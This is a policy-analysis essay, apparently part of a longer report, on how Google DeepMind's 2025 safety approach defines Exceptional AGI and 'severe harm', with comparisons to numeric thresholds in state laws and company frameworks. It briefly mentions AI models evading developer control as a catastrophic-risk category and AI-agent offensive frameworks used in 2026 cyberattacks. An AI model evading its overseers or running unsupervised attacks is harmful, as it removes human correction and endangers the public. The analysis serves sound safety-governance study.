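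| Does it require breadth? | High | High | Partial |
| Is it clear about autonomy? | High | Partial | Partial |
| Is the comparison group clear? | Partial | High | Partial |
| Will it mean the same over time? | Partial | Partial | Partial |

*Levels of AGI* gets only "partial" for testability because it lists requirements for a future benchmark but does not supply one. It gets "high" for autonomy because it rates autonomy on a separate scale, which makes clear that a system can reach a level without acting independently.

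The "high" rating for the breadth of Levels of AGI looks generous. To get that rating, a definition should either fix its domains before anyone sees how a system performs or require the system to handle conditions it was not prepared for. Morris and colleagues did neither in a form that a tester could apply. Aguilera Briones rates OpenAI's definition only "partial" because whoever applies it has to choose which occupations count, but whoever applies Levels of AGI also has to choose which tasks count. Aguilera Briones assigned all the ratings alone and says that independent scorers still need to try the method. The ratings are useful for identifying weaknesses, but they do not establish that one definition is better than another.

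Aguilera Briones also distinguishes a definition's content from who controls it. Google DeepMind wrote the levels, and the choice of benchmarks and any later revision remain linked to the company. This does not make the levels wrong, but it means that if the company announced that its own system was, or was not, Exceptional, outsiders would have no agreed procedure for checking.

### Is AGI too vague to evaluate?

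Heidy Khlaaf objects to the 2025 approach because she thinks AGI is too loosely defined for rigorous scientific evaluation. Her objection is strongest when someone wants a single verdict on a whole system. Two competent testers could follow Morris and colleagues' definition but give the same system different levels because they chose different tasks and interpreted "most" differently, and more data about the system would not settle their disagreement.

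The objection is weaker against the individual parts of the definition. Testers can measure how a system compares with radiologists at reading X-rays if they recruit enough radiologists. *A Definition of AGI* and Burnell and colleagues' framework also show that researchers can specify in advance which abilities count. Researchers have not agreed on one list or committed the money and effort needed to collect the human scores. These obstacles are serious, but they do not make the subject unmeasurable in principle.

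Google replied in April 2025 that its argument did not depend on a strict definition of AGI. Shah and colleagues likewise offer Exceptional AGI as an illustration. This is a good answer for much of the research they propose. For example, they plan to have two copies of a model point out flaws in each other's answers. To test whether this debate helps a human judge, researchers need questions that the judge cannot answer alone. They can then measure directly how often the judge picks the right answer with and without the debate. The experiment works the same way whether the model is at the 97th or the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

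A safety plan that covers systems only up to a certain level needs a way to tell when a system has passed it. Suppose that in 2028 a safety measure from the plan fails on a new system. If the system is an Exceptional AGI, the measure has failed at its intended job. If the system is well beyond that level, the plan leaves its risks for later, so the failure is little evidence against the plan. Without a test, a defender could claim that the system was well beyond the level, a critic could claim that it was not, and neither could show that the other was wrong. Nor could anyone check the claim that Exceptional AGI may plausibly arrive by 2030, because nobody could tell whether it had arrived.

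The reply therefore justifies using the level to choose research, but not to set the boundary of the plan. This gap would be more serious if the company also used the level to decide whether to release a model, but for that it relies on separate tests for particular dangerous capabilities. Aguilera Briones distinguishes definitions that settle public claims from definitions that trigger precautions. The second kind can reasonably tolerate false alarms if that helps it to trigger early. Level 4 serves as an illustration and so triggers nothing, but a rough version could trigger precautions if someone chose a few early signs and said what should happen when they appeared.

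Legg and Dafoe, who helped define the level, want more precision than the reply implies is necessary. In a paper with Burnell and other colleagues, they argue that the lack of good measurements makes it harder for policymakers to govern AI well.

### Where systems stood in late 2026

By September 2026, the best systems had clearly passed the 99th percentile on some of the hardest tasks. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's new model, scored 97.6 per cent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics problems. This score is the share of problems solved rather than a percentile of mathematicians, but the problems span so many branches of mathematics that it would be hard to find anyone who could solve nearly all of them. A large human sample is therefore not needed to see that Astra is above the threshold on this kind of task.

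Most of Astra's other results are harder to match to a level. AGI Society lists 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use; 57.9 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets command-line tasks; and 57.2 per cent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions. Without human scores for the same tasks, these figures do not show which level Astra has reached. A score of 57 per cent would be outstanding on a test where leading specialists can complete only half the tasks, but poor on one where the typical professional completes 90 per cent.

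ARC-AGI-3 does include a human comparison. It tests learning by requiring a system to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the test's levels. This is good evidence that it can match an ordinary person at the task, but not that it is in the top 1 per cent. Its score also depended heavily on the surrounding software. The same model scored 62.7 per cent with the standard set-up and 99.9 per cent with one that kept its reasoning from one request to the next, so testers who wanted to assign it a level would have to choose which score to use. ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that even a perfect score would not prove that a system is an AGI.

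Current systems still fail at some basic tasks, according to the DeepMind Institute's launch essay as reported by Constantin, though the essay adds that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". A benchmark of only difficult problems would miss these failures. Burnell and colleagues want testers to include tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI systems.

A system that slips at random on 3 per cent of its attempts will get five in a row right only 86 per cent of the time. That error rate hardly matters for a single answer to a casual question, but it matters a great deal for an agent that has to read a hundred screens correctly to finish a job.

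The definition of Exceptional AGI leaves open whether a system's performance means its best attempt, its average or what it can do every time. The choice could matter most for easy tasks, where people's scores are close together. If nearly everyone gets 99 per cent of a set of simple questions right, a system that gets 97 per cent is near the bottom of the human range. The same system could be above the 99th percentile in research mathematics and below the 10th at reading a diagram.

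Whether a system that excels at some tasks and fails at others is an Exceptional AGI depends on how many tasks of each kind are on the list used to judge it. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 "Emerging". That rating clearly no longer fits the models of late 2026, which outperform specialists at some of their own work. But the results do not show that any of these models reaches the 99th percentile on "a very high percentage" of non-physical tasks, and their failures at basic tasks are evidence that they don't.

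### The September 2026 dispute

Astra's release brought the problem of defining AGI into the news. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, called it the beginning of "the AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". AGI Society points out that neither of them gave a definition, test or threshold.

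Both men lead companies that benefit if people believe them. Kanchwala, in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, notes that Huang's post also mentioned the Nvidia hardware used to train the model. According to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, this was his second such announcement of the year, and in the first he cited the popularity of AI agents. The claim may still be true, but these commercial interests are a reason to want a test that the companies do not control.

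Shane Legg, who told the Financial Times that it was too early to declare AGI, works for a competitor of OpenAI and so has his own interests, but his case was more specific. According to a report on the same interview by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, he accepted that definitions differ but doubted that Astra met even OpenAI's, which he took to mean the ability to do most economically valuable cognitive work. He agreed that the new models could do some impressive things.

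The AI researcher Gary Marcus answered Huang with a test that he and Miles Brundage had proposed earlier. The test has ten very different tasks, and Marcus and Brundage would count success at eight or more as strong evidence of general ability. It has the advantage of a clear pass mark, set before anyone knew how Astra would perform, but ten tasks are a small sample of what people can do.

AGI Society checked Astra against a long list of proposed tests and found that nobody had run several of them on it. It also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two announcements, OpenAI reported that a more capable internal model had produced a proof for the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. The proof is evidence of what OpenAI's systems can do,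 but only the formalisation and verification count towards a rating for Astra.

### Google's other definitions of AGI

The dispute was about AGI in general, and Exceptional AGI is a different standard from the ones Legg and his colleagues use in public. Legg often speaks of "minimal AGI". He discussed what AGI should mean in *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)*, a December 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast. According to Video Highlight's summary, *The arrival of AGI*, a minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, a standard meant to be neither too high nor too low.

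The DeepMind Institute's definition, a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain, is less clear about how good the system must be. If the standard is an ordinary person's brain, the definition is close to minimal AGI. If it includes the capabilities of the greatest composers and physicists, the standard is above the 99th percentile. The institute says its essays express their authors' views, not Google's official position, so this definition does not formally bind the company.

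| Standard | Whom the system must match | Range of abilities | Does one serious weakness rule it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptional AGI | The 99th percentile of skilled adults | Most of a wide range of non-physical tasks | Not necessarily |
| Minimal AGI | Most people | The cognitive tasks that people can typically do | Yes, if most people lack that weakness |
| DeepMind Institute's AGI | The human brain, at an unstated level of skill | All its cognitive capabilities | Yes |
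| Full score in *A Definition of AGI* | A well-educated adult | Ten domains | Yes |
| Top profile of Burnell and colleagues | The 99th percentile of adults with secondary education | Ten faculties | Yes |

Results from late 2026 suggest that a system could reach Exceptional AGI before minimal AGI, even though matching the best specialists sounds harder than matching most people. AI systems have overtaken specialists in some fields while still failing at some basic tasks. If testers counted mainly professional tasks, a system could qualify as Exceptional while still falling short of minimal AGI.

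Legg gives minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028, a prediction he repeated in the September interview. His forecast is about when AI will stop failing at ordinary tasks, whereas the 2025 safety approach is concerned with systems whose work even experts struggle to check. A developer that waited for minimal AGI before preparing for those systems could start too late.

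## What counts as "severe harm"?

Google DeepMind's 2025 approach covers only harm from incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Shah and colleagues describe the two ends of the range in their introduction but don't give a threshold.

At the lower end of the scale is any harm that "happens regularly", such as the crash of a self-driving car. Google DeepMind does not count such a crash as severe because cars with human drivers often have fatal crashes. At the upper end are existential risks that would permanently destroy humanity. Google DeepMind writes that society, not the company, must decide about everything in between, and that the decision depends on how much risk society will tolerate and what it understands by harm.

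The upper end drew press attention. Fortune (2025) reported that, according to the paper, human-level AI could plausibly arrive by 2030 and "permanently destroy humanity". Shah and colleagues do think AGI could pose a risk of severe harm, but the phrase Fortune quoted comes from their explanation of that term and is not a forecast.

The undecided range runs from a car crash, which usually kills a few people at most, to human extinction, which would kill more than eight billion. Other passages in the paper give conflicting hints about where the threshold might lie. When Shah and colleagues explain why they leave out mistakes by AI systems, they call severe harm "a very high bar" and say that good safety practices have made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. In 1984 a gas leak at a badly maintained pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Either an accident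 of that size falls below the bar, or it was one of the extremely unlikely exceptions.

The bar seems lower in Google DeepMind's discussion of misuse. Google DeepMind writes that laws, police forces and intelligence services are fairly effective at stopping people who want to inflict severe harm on society, for example when police intercept an attack. Most attacks that police intercept would have killed dozens or hundreds of people and would not have threatened humanity as a whole.

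The definition also leaves unclear whether harm to "humanity" must affect people in many countries or whether the destruction of one large city would be enough. "Incident" suggests an event with a beginning and an end, which fits an attack or an accident better than a harm that builds up over decades.

### The argument for the limit

Shah and colleagues argue that people are bad at forecasting what a fast-changing technology will do, so early safety measures may target the wrong thing, in which case users lose some of the benefits without becoming safer. They give airline regulation as an example of rules that did more harm than good. Deregulation brought significant economic benefits and, according to the research they cite, did not make flying more dangerous.

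When the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, it gave up control of fares and routes, but the Federal Aviation Administration kept its authority over safety. Because the safety rules stayed in place, the episode is weak evidence that early safety rules backfire, though it is good evidence that some rules are expensive and protect nobody.

For most risks, Shah and colleagues recommend what they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases a technology in progressively wider stages, looks for problems through monitoring, incident reports and bug bounties (payments to outsiders who find flaws), and adds a measure to address each problem that appears. Developers take some precautions before release, but most of the progress in safety comes from experience. Developers of self-driving cars do this, moving to more demanding conditions as they find and fix faults.

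This strategy allows harm to happen before the fix. Suppose a new kind of fault kills ten people each time it occurs, and engineers have to see it five times before they understand it. Fifty people would die before the fix. If the same fault killed ten million people each time, even one occurrence would be intolerable, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to learn from it. In general, if each incident does an amount of harm *L* and a fix takes *n* incidents, the total harm before the fix is *n* × *L*, which is intolerable even for *n* = 1 when *L* is large enough.

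Severe harms therefore need precaution, meaning that developers have to anticipate and prevent them before the first one happens. Shah and colleagues take their example from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear, at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, that an atomic explosion could start a fusion chain reaction in the atmosphere. The physicists could not safely test this by setting off a bomb, so they had to rule it out by calculation.

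The physicists could compare how fast burning air would produce energy with how fast it would lose it, and Teller and two colleagues still recommended further study when they wrote up the work in 1946. AI developers have no equivalent calculation, because no comparable theory predicts what a trained neural network will do. Shah and colleagues rely mainly on experiments, such as giving a model harmless tasks that stand in for dangerous ones. They also assume that capabilities will grow gradually enough for such tests to give warning. Their precaution therefore still involves a good deal of observation. Developers watch for what a model could do before it has done any damage, and this protects people only if the warning signs appear before the first disaster.

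But because precautionary work begins before the evidence is in, some of it will prove unnecessary, disproportionate or impossible to put into practice. Shah and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma, a term from the first International AI Safety Report, and it is one reason they defer the most speculative risks. They also want careful cost-benefit analysis wherever a safety measure would limit the benefits of AGI. This requires estimating how bad the harm would be and how much it matters to prevent it, and an open threshold for severe harm helps little with either.

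Because severe harms need a radically different method from most others, Shah and colleagues confine their plan to them, while acknowledging that other risks are important. This division of labour is sensible, and it affects the plan's aims more than its methods, because a model that refuses to help attack a power grid will probably also refuse to help attack a small company. But it assumes that developers can tell in advance which risks belong in the plan. That is easy for a fire in the atmosphere, which would be a catastrophe if it happened at all. Most dangers vary in size, so developers have to rely more on the lower end of the definition to decide which ones to include.

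### Frequency and size

Road crashes killed 1.16 million people in 2025, according to the World Health Organization's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Under Shah and colleagues' definition, these deaths are not severe harm, because the definition applies to each incident separately and a single crash rarely kills more than a few people.

A plan against catastrophes can reasonably focus on how much damage a single event can do. But the rule about regular harms excludes car crashes because they happen often, which is a separate matter from how much damage each one does. In 1896, Bridget Driscoll became the first pedestrian killed by a car in Britain when she was hit in London. Fatal car crashes were not yet regular, but hers was no closer to harming humanity than the crashes of 2025.

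The rule misclassifies events that are both large and recurrent. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Whether that counts as "regularly" depends on whether one thinks in years or centuries, but the 1918 pandemic killed tens of millions of people, and it would be absurd to say that it did not significantly harm humanity because others followed it. Shah and colleagues would surely agree, since they want to prevent devastating biological attacks.

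The answer also depends on how broadly one describes the harm. Shah and colleagues compare a self-driving car's crash with crashes that human drivers cause, so they are asking whether that kind of harm is familiar, whatever its cause. Road crashes are familiar, but a software fault that sent ten thousand cars off the road in the same minute would be new, even though each crash would look ordinary on its own.

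This matters for AI because copies of one model can run in many places at once. Shah and colleagues make a similar point about misuse. One person today can use a car as a weapon, but in future one person may be able to use a fleet of cars. Anyone applying their definition would have to decide whether the fleet's attack was one incident, which might be severe, or hundreds, each of a kind that already happens regularly.

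### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

A harm that is rare when researchers write a plan can become common later, and cyberattacks that use AI are an example. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber-defence agency, announced "a marked rise" in them since September. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs in which AI agents look for weaknesses in a computer system and exploit them. Security specialists originally designed these programs to test defences, but with cheap open models, they let attackers work quickly, search exhaustively and run many attacks at little cost. One of them, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack that compromised the European Commission in October.

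Figures from Japan indicate how fast such a change can be. In *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026), Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, counted the reports businesses had sent it about unauthorised access to personal data. The daily averages below are calculated from its monthly totals.

| Period in 2026 | Reports | Average per day | Reports known to involve more than a million people |
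|---|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 | 6 |
| May | 163 | 5.3 | 0 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 | 1 |
| July | 212 | 6.8 | 2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 | 5 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 | 5 |
| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 | 22 |

Together these incidents exposed the data of about 260 million people. The total is roughly twice Japan's population because many people were victims more than once. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) adds that businesses had reported only 1,256 incidents in all of the previous financial year. The count is provisional. It omits banks and telecommunications companies, and it may count some incidents twice, because a company and its contractor can both report the same one. It also does not record the attackers' methods, but *Double Trouble* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site Nippon.com, attributes many of the attacks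 to AI tools.

Leaks like these are probably not severe harm on any reading of the definition. At least 588 of the 830 reports in October involved 100,000 people or fewer, and losing control of personal data, though sometimes costly, is rarely catastrophic. The rule about regular harms is therefore right to exclude these leaks, but not because they are regular. They fall short because each does limited damage, which was equally true in April, when businesses reported five or six a day.

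Larger attacks are harder for the rule to handle. Shah and colleagues' example of misuse is a hacker who uses an AI system to attack critical infrastructure, and the NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns that Britain will face such AI-powered attacks within two years. Suppose these attacks began to succeed every month and cut off power or water to whole cities. Read literally, the rule would no longer count them as severe harm, because they would have become regular. They would then fall outside the scope of a plan meant to prevent them, and this would happen sooner if the world's safeguards were weaker.

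A defender of the rule could reply that "attacks on infrastructure" is too broad a category. If short power cuts became regular but a month-long national blackout remained unheard of, the blackout would still count as severe. This is a fair reply, but it depends on how large each attack is, and once size is taken into account, frequency adds nothing to the definition.

Frequent small attacks can also make a very large one more likely. Suppose each attack independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing catastrophic damage. The chance of at least one catastrophic attack is then about 10 per cent after 1,000 attacks (1 − 0.9999^1,000) and 63 per cent after 10,000. The Japanese figures fit this pattern on a smaller scale. Businesses reported 22 leaks involving more than a million people in the first sixteen days of October, compared with 19 in the previous six months.

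### Harms that people can learn from

The rule makes more sense as a shortcut for asking whether people can tolerate a harm long enough to learn from it. If a harm happens regularly and humanity carries on, each occurrence must be bearable, and each gives investigators another chance to find the cause. An "observe and mitigate" approach can work for such a harm, so a plan for cases where that approach fails doesn't need to cover it. This is the most charitable reading, and it fits the reason Shah and colleagues give for limiting their scope.

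Road safety partly supports it. WHO reports that road deaths per head of population fell by 21 per cent between 2011 and 2025, even though the world gained more than a billion motor vehicles. Many governments have adopted the safe system approach, which accepts that people will make mistakes and uses safer roads, better vehicles and lower speeds to make crashes survivable. Ten countries halved their road deaths in the decade to 2021.

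Progress has nevertheless been slow. Total deaths fell by only 9 per cent over the longer period, according to *WHO new data*, a summary by the road-safety charity iRAP. If the decline was steady, about 18 million people died on the roads in those fifteen years. In WHO's African region, deaths rose by 17 per cent. Safety specialists already knew that helmets, lower speeds and better roads save lives, but governments still had to pay for the roads and enforce the laws. A harm that is small enough to learn from can therefore still kill a great many people, because the lessons take time to spread.

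The NCSC's findings on cyberattacks give some support to this reading of the rule. The attackers did not exploit new kinds of weakness, and organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks the agency had seen by following established good practice. The attacks were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, but the agency warned that future tools might be stealthier. Martin also reports that David Chismon, one of the agency's chief technology officers, warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

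Attacks can also multiply too quickly for experience with earlier ones to be of much use. In Japan the daily number of reports rose fivefold from September to the first half of October, and in 197 of the October cases the number of victims was still unknown. A company can quickly fix a known flaw in its own software, but thousands of other organisations then have to install the fix, and attacks may multiply faster than they can do so.

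Small incidents also have to resemble large ones for their lessons to carry over. A retailer that loses its customer records learns to protect its servers better, but it learns much less about how an attacker might damage a power station's control systems. Regular small attacks are therefore poor evidence that an observe-and-mitigate approach will be enough for the biggest ones.

A wording closer to the purpose of the limit would be that a harm is severe if even its first occurrence would be unacceptable. This test excludes the crash of one self-driving car and includes a fire in the atmosphere. It would also include monthly blackouts of whole cities, as long as people found each one intolerable, however many came before it. The test does not produce a number either, because somebody still has to decide what is unacceptable.

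### Leaving the threshold to society

Google DeepMind has good reason not to decide alone what counts as severe harm. The company stands to profit from AGI, while people who never use its products would share the danger. If it set the threshold itself, it would be deciding how much harm those people must accept. When the paper came out, Shane Legg said in Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* (2025) that regulation had to be part of society's response. He said AGI would be a very powerful technology and "it can and should be regulated", so by "society" he at least partly means governments.

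Shah and colleagues do not name a parliament, regulator or international body that should set the threshold for severe harm, or propose a procedure or date for setting it. They say developing a broad consensus on standards is crucial, but place the governance questions that need wider public involvement outside the paper's scope. AGI could harm people in every country, and no existing body has clear authority to decide for all of them.

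Whoever took on the task would also need a clearer question. Shah and colleagues want society's "collective risk tolerance" to guide the decision, but risk tolerance is about how high a chance of harm people will accept, which doesn't determine how severe the harm would be. People could all agree that destroying a city would be severe and still disagree about whether a one-in-a-million yearly chance of it was low enough to accept.

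It is also not obvious how to find out what a society tolerates. Governments have long lived with more than a million road deaths a year, which suggests a high tolerance. But when WHO published its figures in July 2026, its Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said that all road deaths were preventable and "none are acceptable". The same day, world leaders adopted a declaration to speed up work towards halving road deaths and serious injuries by 2030, compared with 2021. Judging society's tolerance by these statements would lead to a much lower threshold than judging it by the number of deaths.

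Governments also tend to make such decisions after something has gone wrong. Xinhua reports that on 30 October 2026, after the leaks in Japan had exposed hundreds of millions of records, the government's chief spokesman, Minoru Kihara, said that large-scale leaks were increasing rapidly and promised emergency measures. This response is an example of "observe and mitigate" on a national scale. For severe harms, the public would have to choose a threshold before the first incident, when there is the least pressure to do so.

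The paper's own example of precaution supports calculating a risk in advance, but it is a poor model of public authority over risk because society had no say. Nautilus describes how J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the atomic bomb's design, brought the worry about igniting the atmosphere to Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project. Compton drove him to a lake so that they could talk in secret. The end of all life would be severe harm, and no public debate was needed to establish that. But somebody had to decide how small the chance must be before the tests could go ahead, and a few scientists decided this on everyone's behalf without telling them.

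Until a public body sets a threshold, developers have to judge for themselves. To test a model for dangerous capabilities, they have to choose which dangers to test for. Shah and colleagues want heightened safeguards to begin at the point where the risk justifies them, and someone at the company has to decide where that is.

Like the loosely defined capability level, the open threshold does little damage to the research, but it makes the company harder to hold to account. If an AI system helped someone cause a disaster that killed 5,000 people, critics could say the plan was meant to prevent exactly that kind of harm. The company could answer that the disaster fell below the threshold, or that society had never set one. The company could have respected society's authority just as well by proposing a provisional figure, open to public correction, which would have given both sides something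 definite to argue about. Some laws and other developers' policies state a threshold in deaths or dollars.

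## How does that bar compare with definitions that use numbers?

Published thresholds for catastrophic harm from AI run from just over 50 deaths to tens of thousands. The highest comes from *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which Shah and colleagues cite for their own focus on severe risks. The paper proposes testing models for risks of "extreme" scale, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage. It also includes disruption of the social and political order, such as a war between states, but gives no figure for it.

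The paper by Shevlane and colleagues has nearly the same scope as the 2025 approach by Shah and colleagues, and Sebastian Farquhar, Lewis Ho and Allan Dafoe worked on both. Both documents address misuse and misalignment but leave out structural risks and the errors of incompetent systems. Shah and colleagues dropped the earlier paper's figures, which had been offered only as examples.

### The thresholds

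OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, also uses the term "severe harm", but defines it with numbers. A harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. These figures may change. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the most serious capability thresholds in it. OpenAI was still applying the framework on 1 September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached one of those thresholds.

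Two American states have put much lower figures into law. California enacted Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025. It concerns "catastrophic risk", which the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

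- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act originally had its own standard, "critical harm", which required at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amendment in March 2026 that replaced it. New York and California now use the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

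Anthropic manages catastrophic risks under its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect in July. In June, Anthropic (2026) recommended that lawmakers adopt a definition in line with the one in California's SB 53. That law already applies to the company, which has published a separate compliance framework for it.

The European Union's AI Act defines a systemic risk as one that comes from a model's high-impact capabilities, can spread at scale, and significantly affects the EU market, public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes this definition more concrete by naming four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.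 OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which serves as both the company's public summary under the code and the framework SB 53 requires, covers the same four risks. It includes California's figures in its own definition of systemic risk.

| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Required cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues: severe harm | No figure | No figure | Misuse or misalignment, to be within the plan |
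| Shevlane and colleagues: extreme risk | Tens of thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Misuse or misalignment |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars | None in the definition, but the framework tracks only certain capabilities |
| California and New York: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | CBRN weapon help, unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or evading control |
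| Anthropic's proposal for legislation: catastrophic risk | In line with California | In line with California | In line with California |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework: systemic risk | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or loss | Four kinds of risk |
| EU: systemic risk | No figure | No figure | High-impact capabilities; four kinds of risk in the code |

The gap between the state laws and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is wider for damage than for casualties. If "thousands" means at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold is 40 times California's for casualties and 200 times California's for damage. The thresholds therefore differ most for attacks that destroy property but kill few people. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage, by a White House estimate. If an AI system carried out a similar attack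 unsupervised, and most of the losses counted as property, the damage would easily exceed California's threshold but fall far below OpenAI's.

### Three invented incidents

Suppose a terrorist group uses expert help from a model to make a chemical or biological weapon. Every definition in the table covers this cause, so only the size of the harm determines whether the attack qualifies. In the first version, the attack kills 60 people and causes $2 billion in property damage. In the second it kills 5,000 people, and in the third it kills a million.

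| Definition | 60 deaths and $2 billion | 5,000 deaths | One million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Anthropic's proposal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU code of practice | Yes, because of the kind of risk | Yes, because of the kind of risk | Yes, because of the kind of risk |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No | Yes | Yes |
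| Shevlane and colleagues | No | Not on deaths alone | Yes |
| Shah and colleagues | Probably not | No answer | Yes, on any reasonable reading |

OpenAI's answer about the attack that kills 60 people depends on which of its two frameworks is used, because they have different purposes. OpenAI uses the Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements and the Preparedness Framework for what it considers the most serious risks. It says that the definitions may differ.

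The attack that kills 5,000 people is severe harm under OpenAI's definition, but its death toll alone doesn't make it extreme under Shevlane and colleagues'. It could still count as extreme if its wider consequences were large enough. The attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, killed nearly 3,000 people, and within a month the United States was at war in Afghanistan. A number would help the 2025 approach most in this case, because Shah and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether 5,000 deaths are severe harm.

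A company may still guard against a danger marked "no" in the table. OpenAI applies its harm threshold to a whole area of capability, and asks whether that area includes at least one plausible route to severe harm. Biology qualifies because the worst attacks could kill millions. Once a model can help a novice make a known biological weapon, OpenAI requires safeguards before release, and those safeguards would also hinder an attack that kills 60 people. OpenAI therefore uses the threshold mainly to choose which capabilities to watch, rather than to classify incidents afterwards.

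### When the cause matters more than the toll

Whether a harm counts can depend on its cause as well as the number of deaths. Suppose that 5,000 patients die because hospitals follow a model's mistaken advice about drug doses. The model has not helped with a weapon, committed an unsupervised crime or escaped anyone's control, so this is not a catastrophic risk under California or New York law. The deaths meet OpenAI's figure, but none of the capabilities OpenAI tracks covers medical advice. Shevlane and colleagues leave out harm from incompetent models, and Shah and colleagues would call this case a mistake, which their plan does not cover.

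California's SB 53 counts a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A hacker who directs each step, as the one in Shah and colleagues' example of misuse might, is arguably supervising the model. On that reading, the attack would not be a catastrophic risk, however many people it killed, unless the model had also evaded control. A court might decide that the legislature did not mean a criminal's supervision, but the wording does not settle the question. OpenAI tracks cyber capabilities whether or not a person directs the attack.

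Some definitions also depend on what AI has added. SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could get in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. To track a capability, OpenAI requires the harm to be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it at the same scale or cost without frontier AI, using tools like those available in 2021. This requirement serves some of the same purpose as Shah and colleagues' rule about harms that happen regularly, and serves it better. If AI made attacks on power grids happen regularly, they would still be new compared with 2021, so OpenAI would have no reason to stop tracking the capability behind them.

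### What a number makes possible

A legislature can base legal duties on a numerical threshold, as California's did in SB 53. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and review it every year. They must also regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. If a catastrophic risk leads to actual harm, the developer must report it within 15 days of discovering the incident, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies are large enough for the full set of duties, and names Google DeepMind as one of them. Google DeepMind therefore has legal duties that depend on a threshold of 50 people, whatever Shah and colleagues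 mean by severe harm.

The law also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. To enforce this, a prosecutor has to know what risk a statement refers to. If a company announced that its model posed no risk of "significantly harming humanity", a prosecutor would find it very hard to prove the claim false, because the company could always say it had meant a larger harm.

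A common figure also makes companies easier to compare. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a framework to comply with SB 53, so a reader can ask both companies whether a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths. A reader could not usefully compare OpenAI's assessment of "severe harm" with Google DeepMind's, even though both companies use that term.

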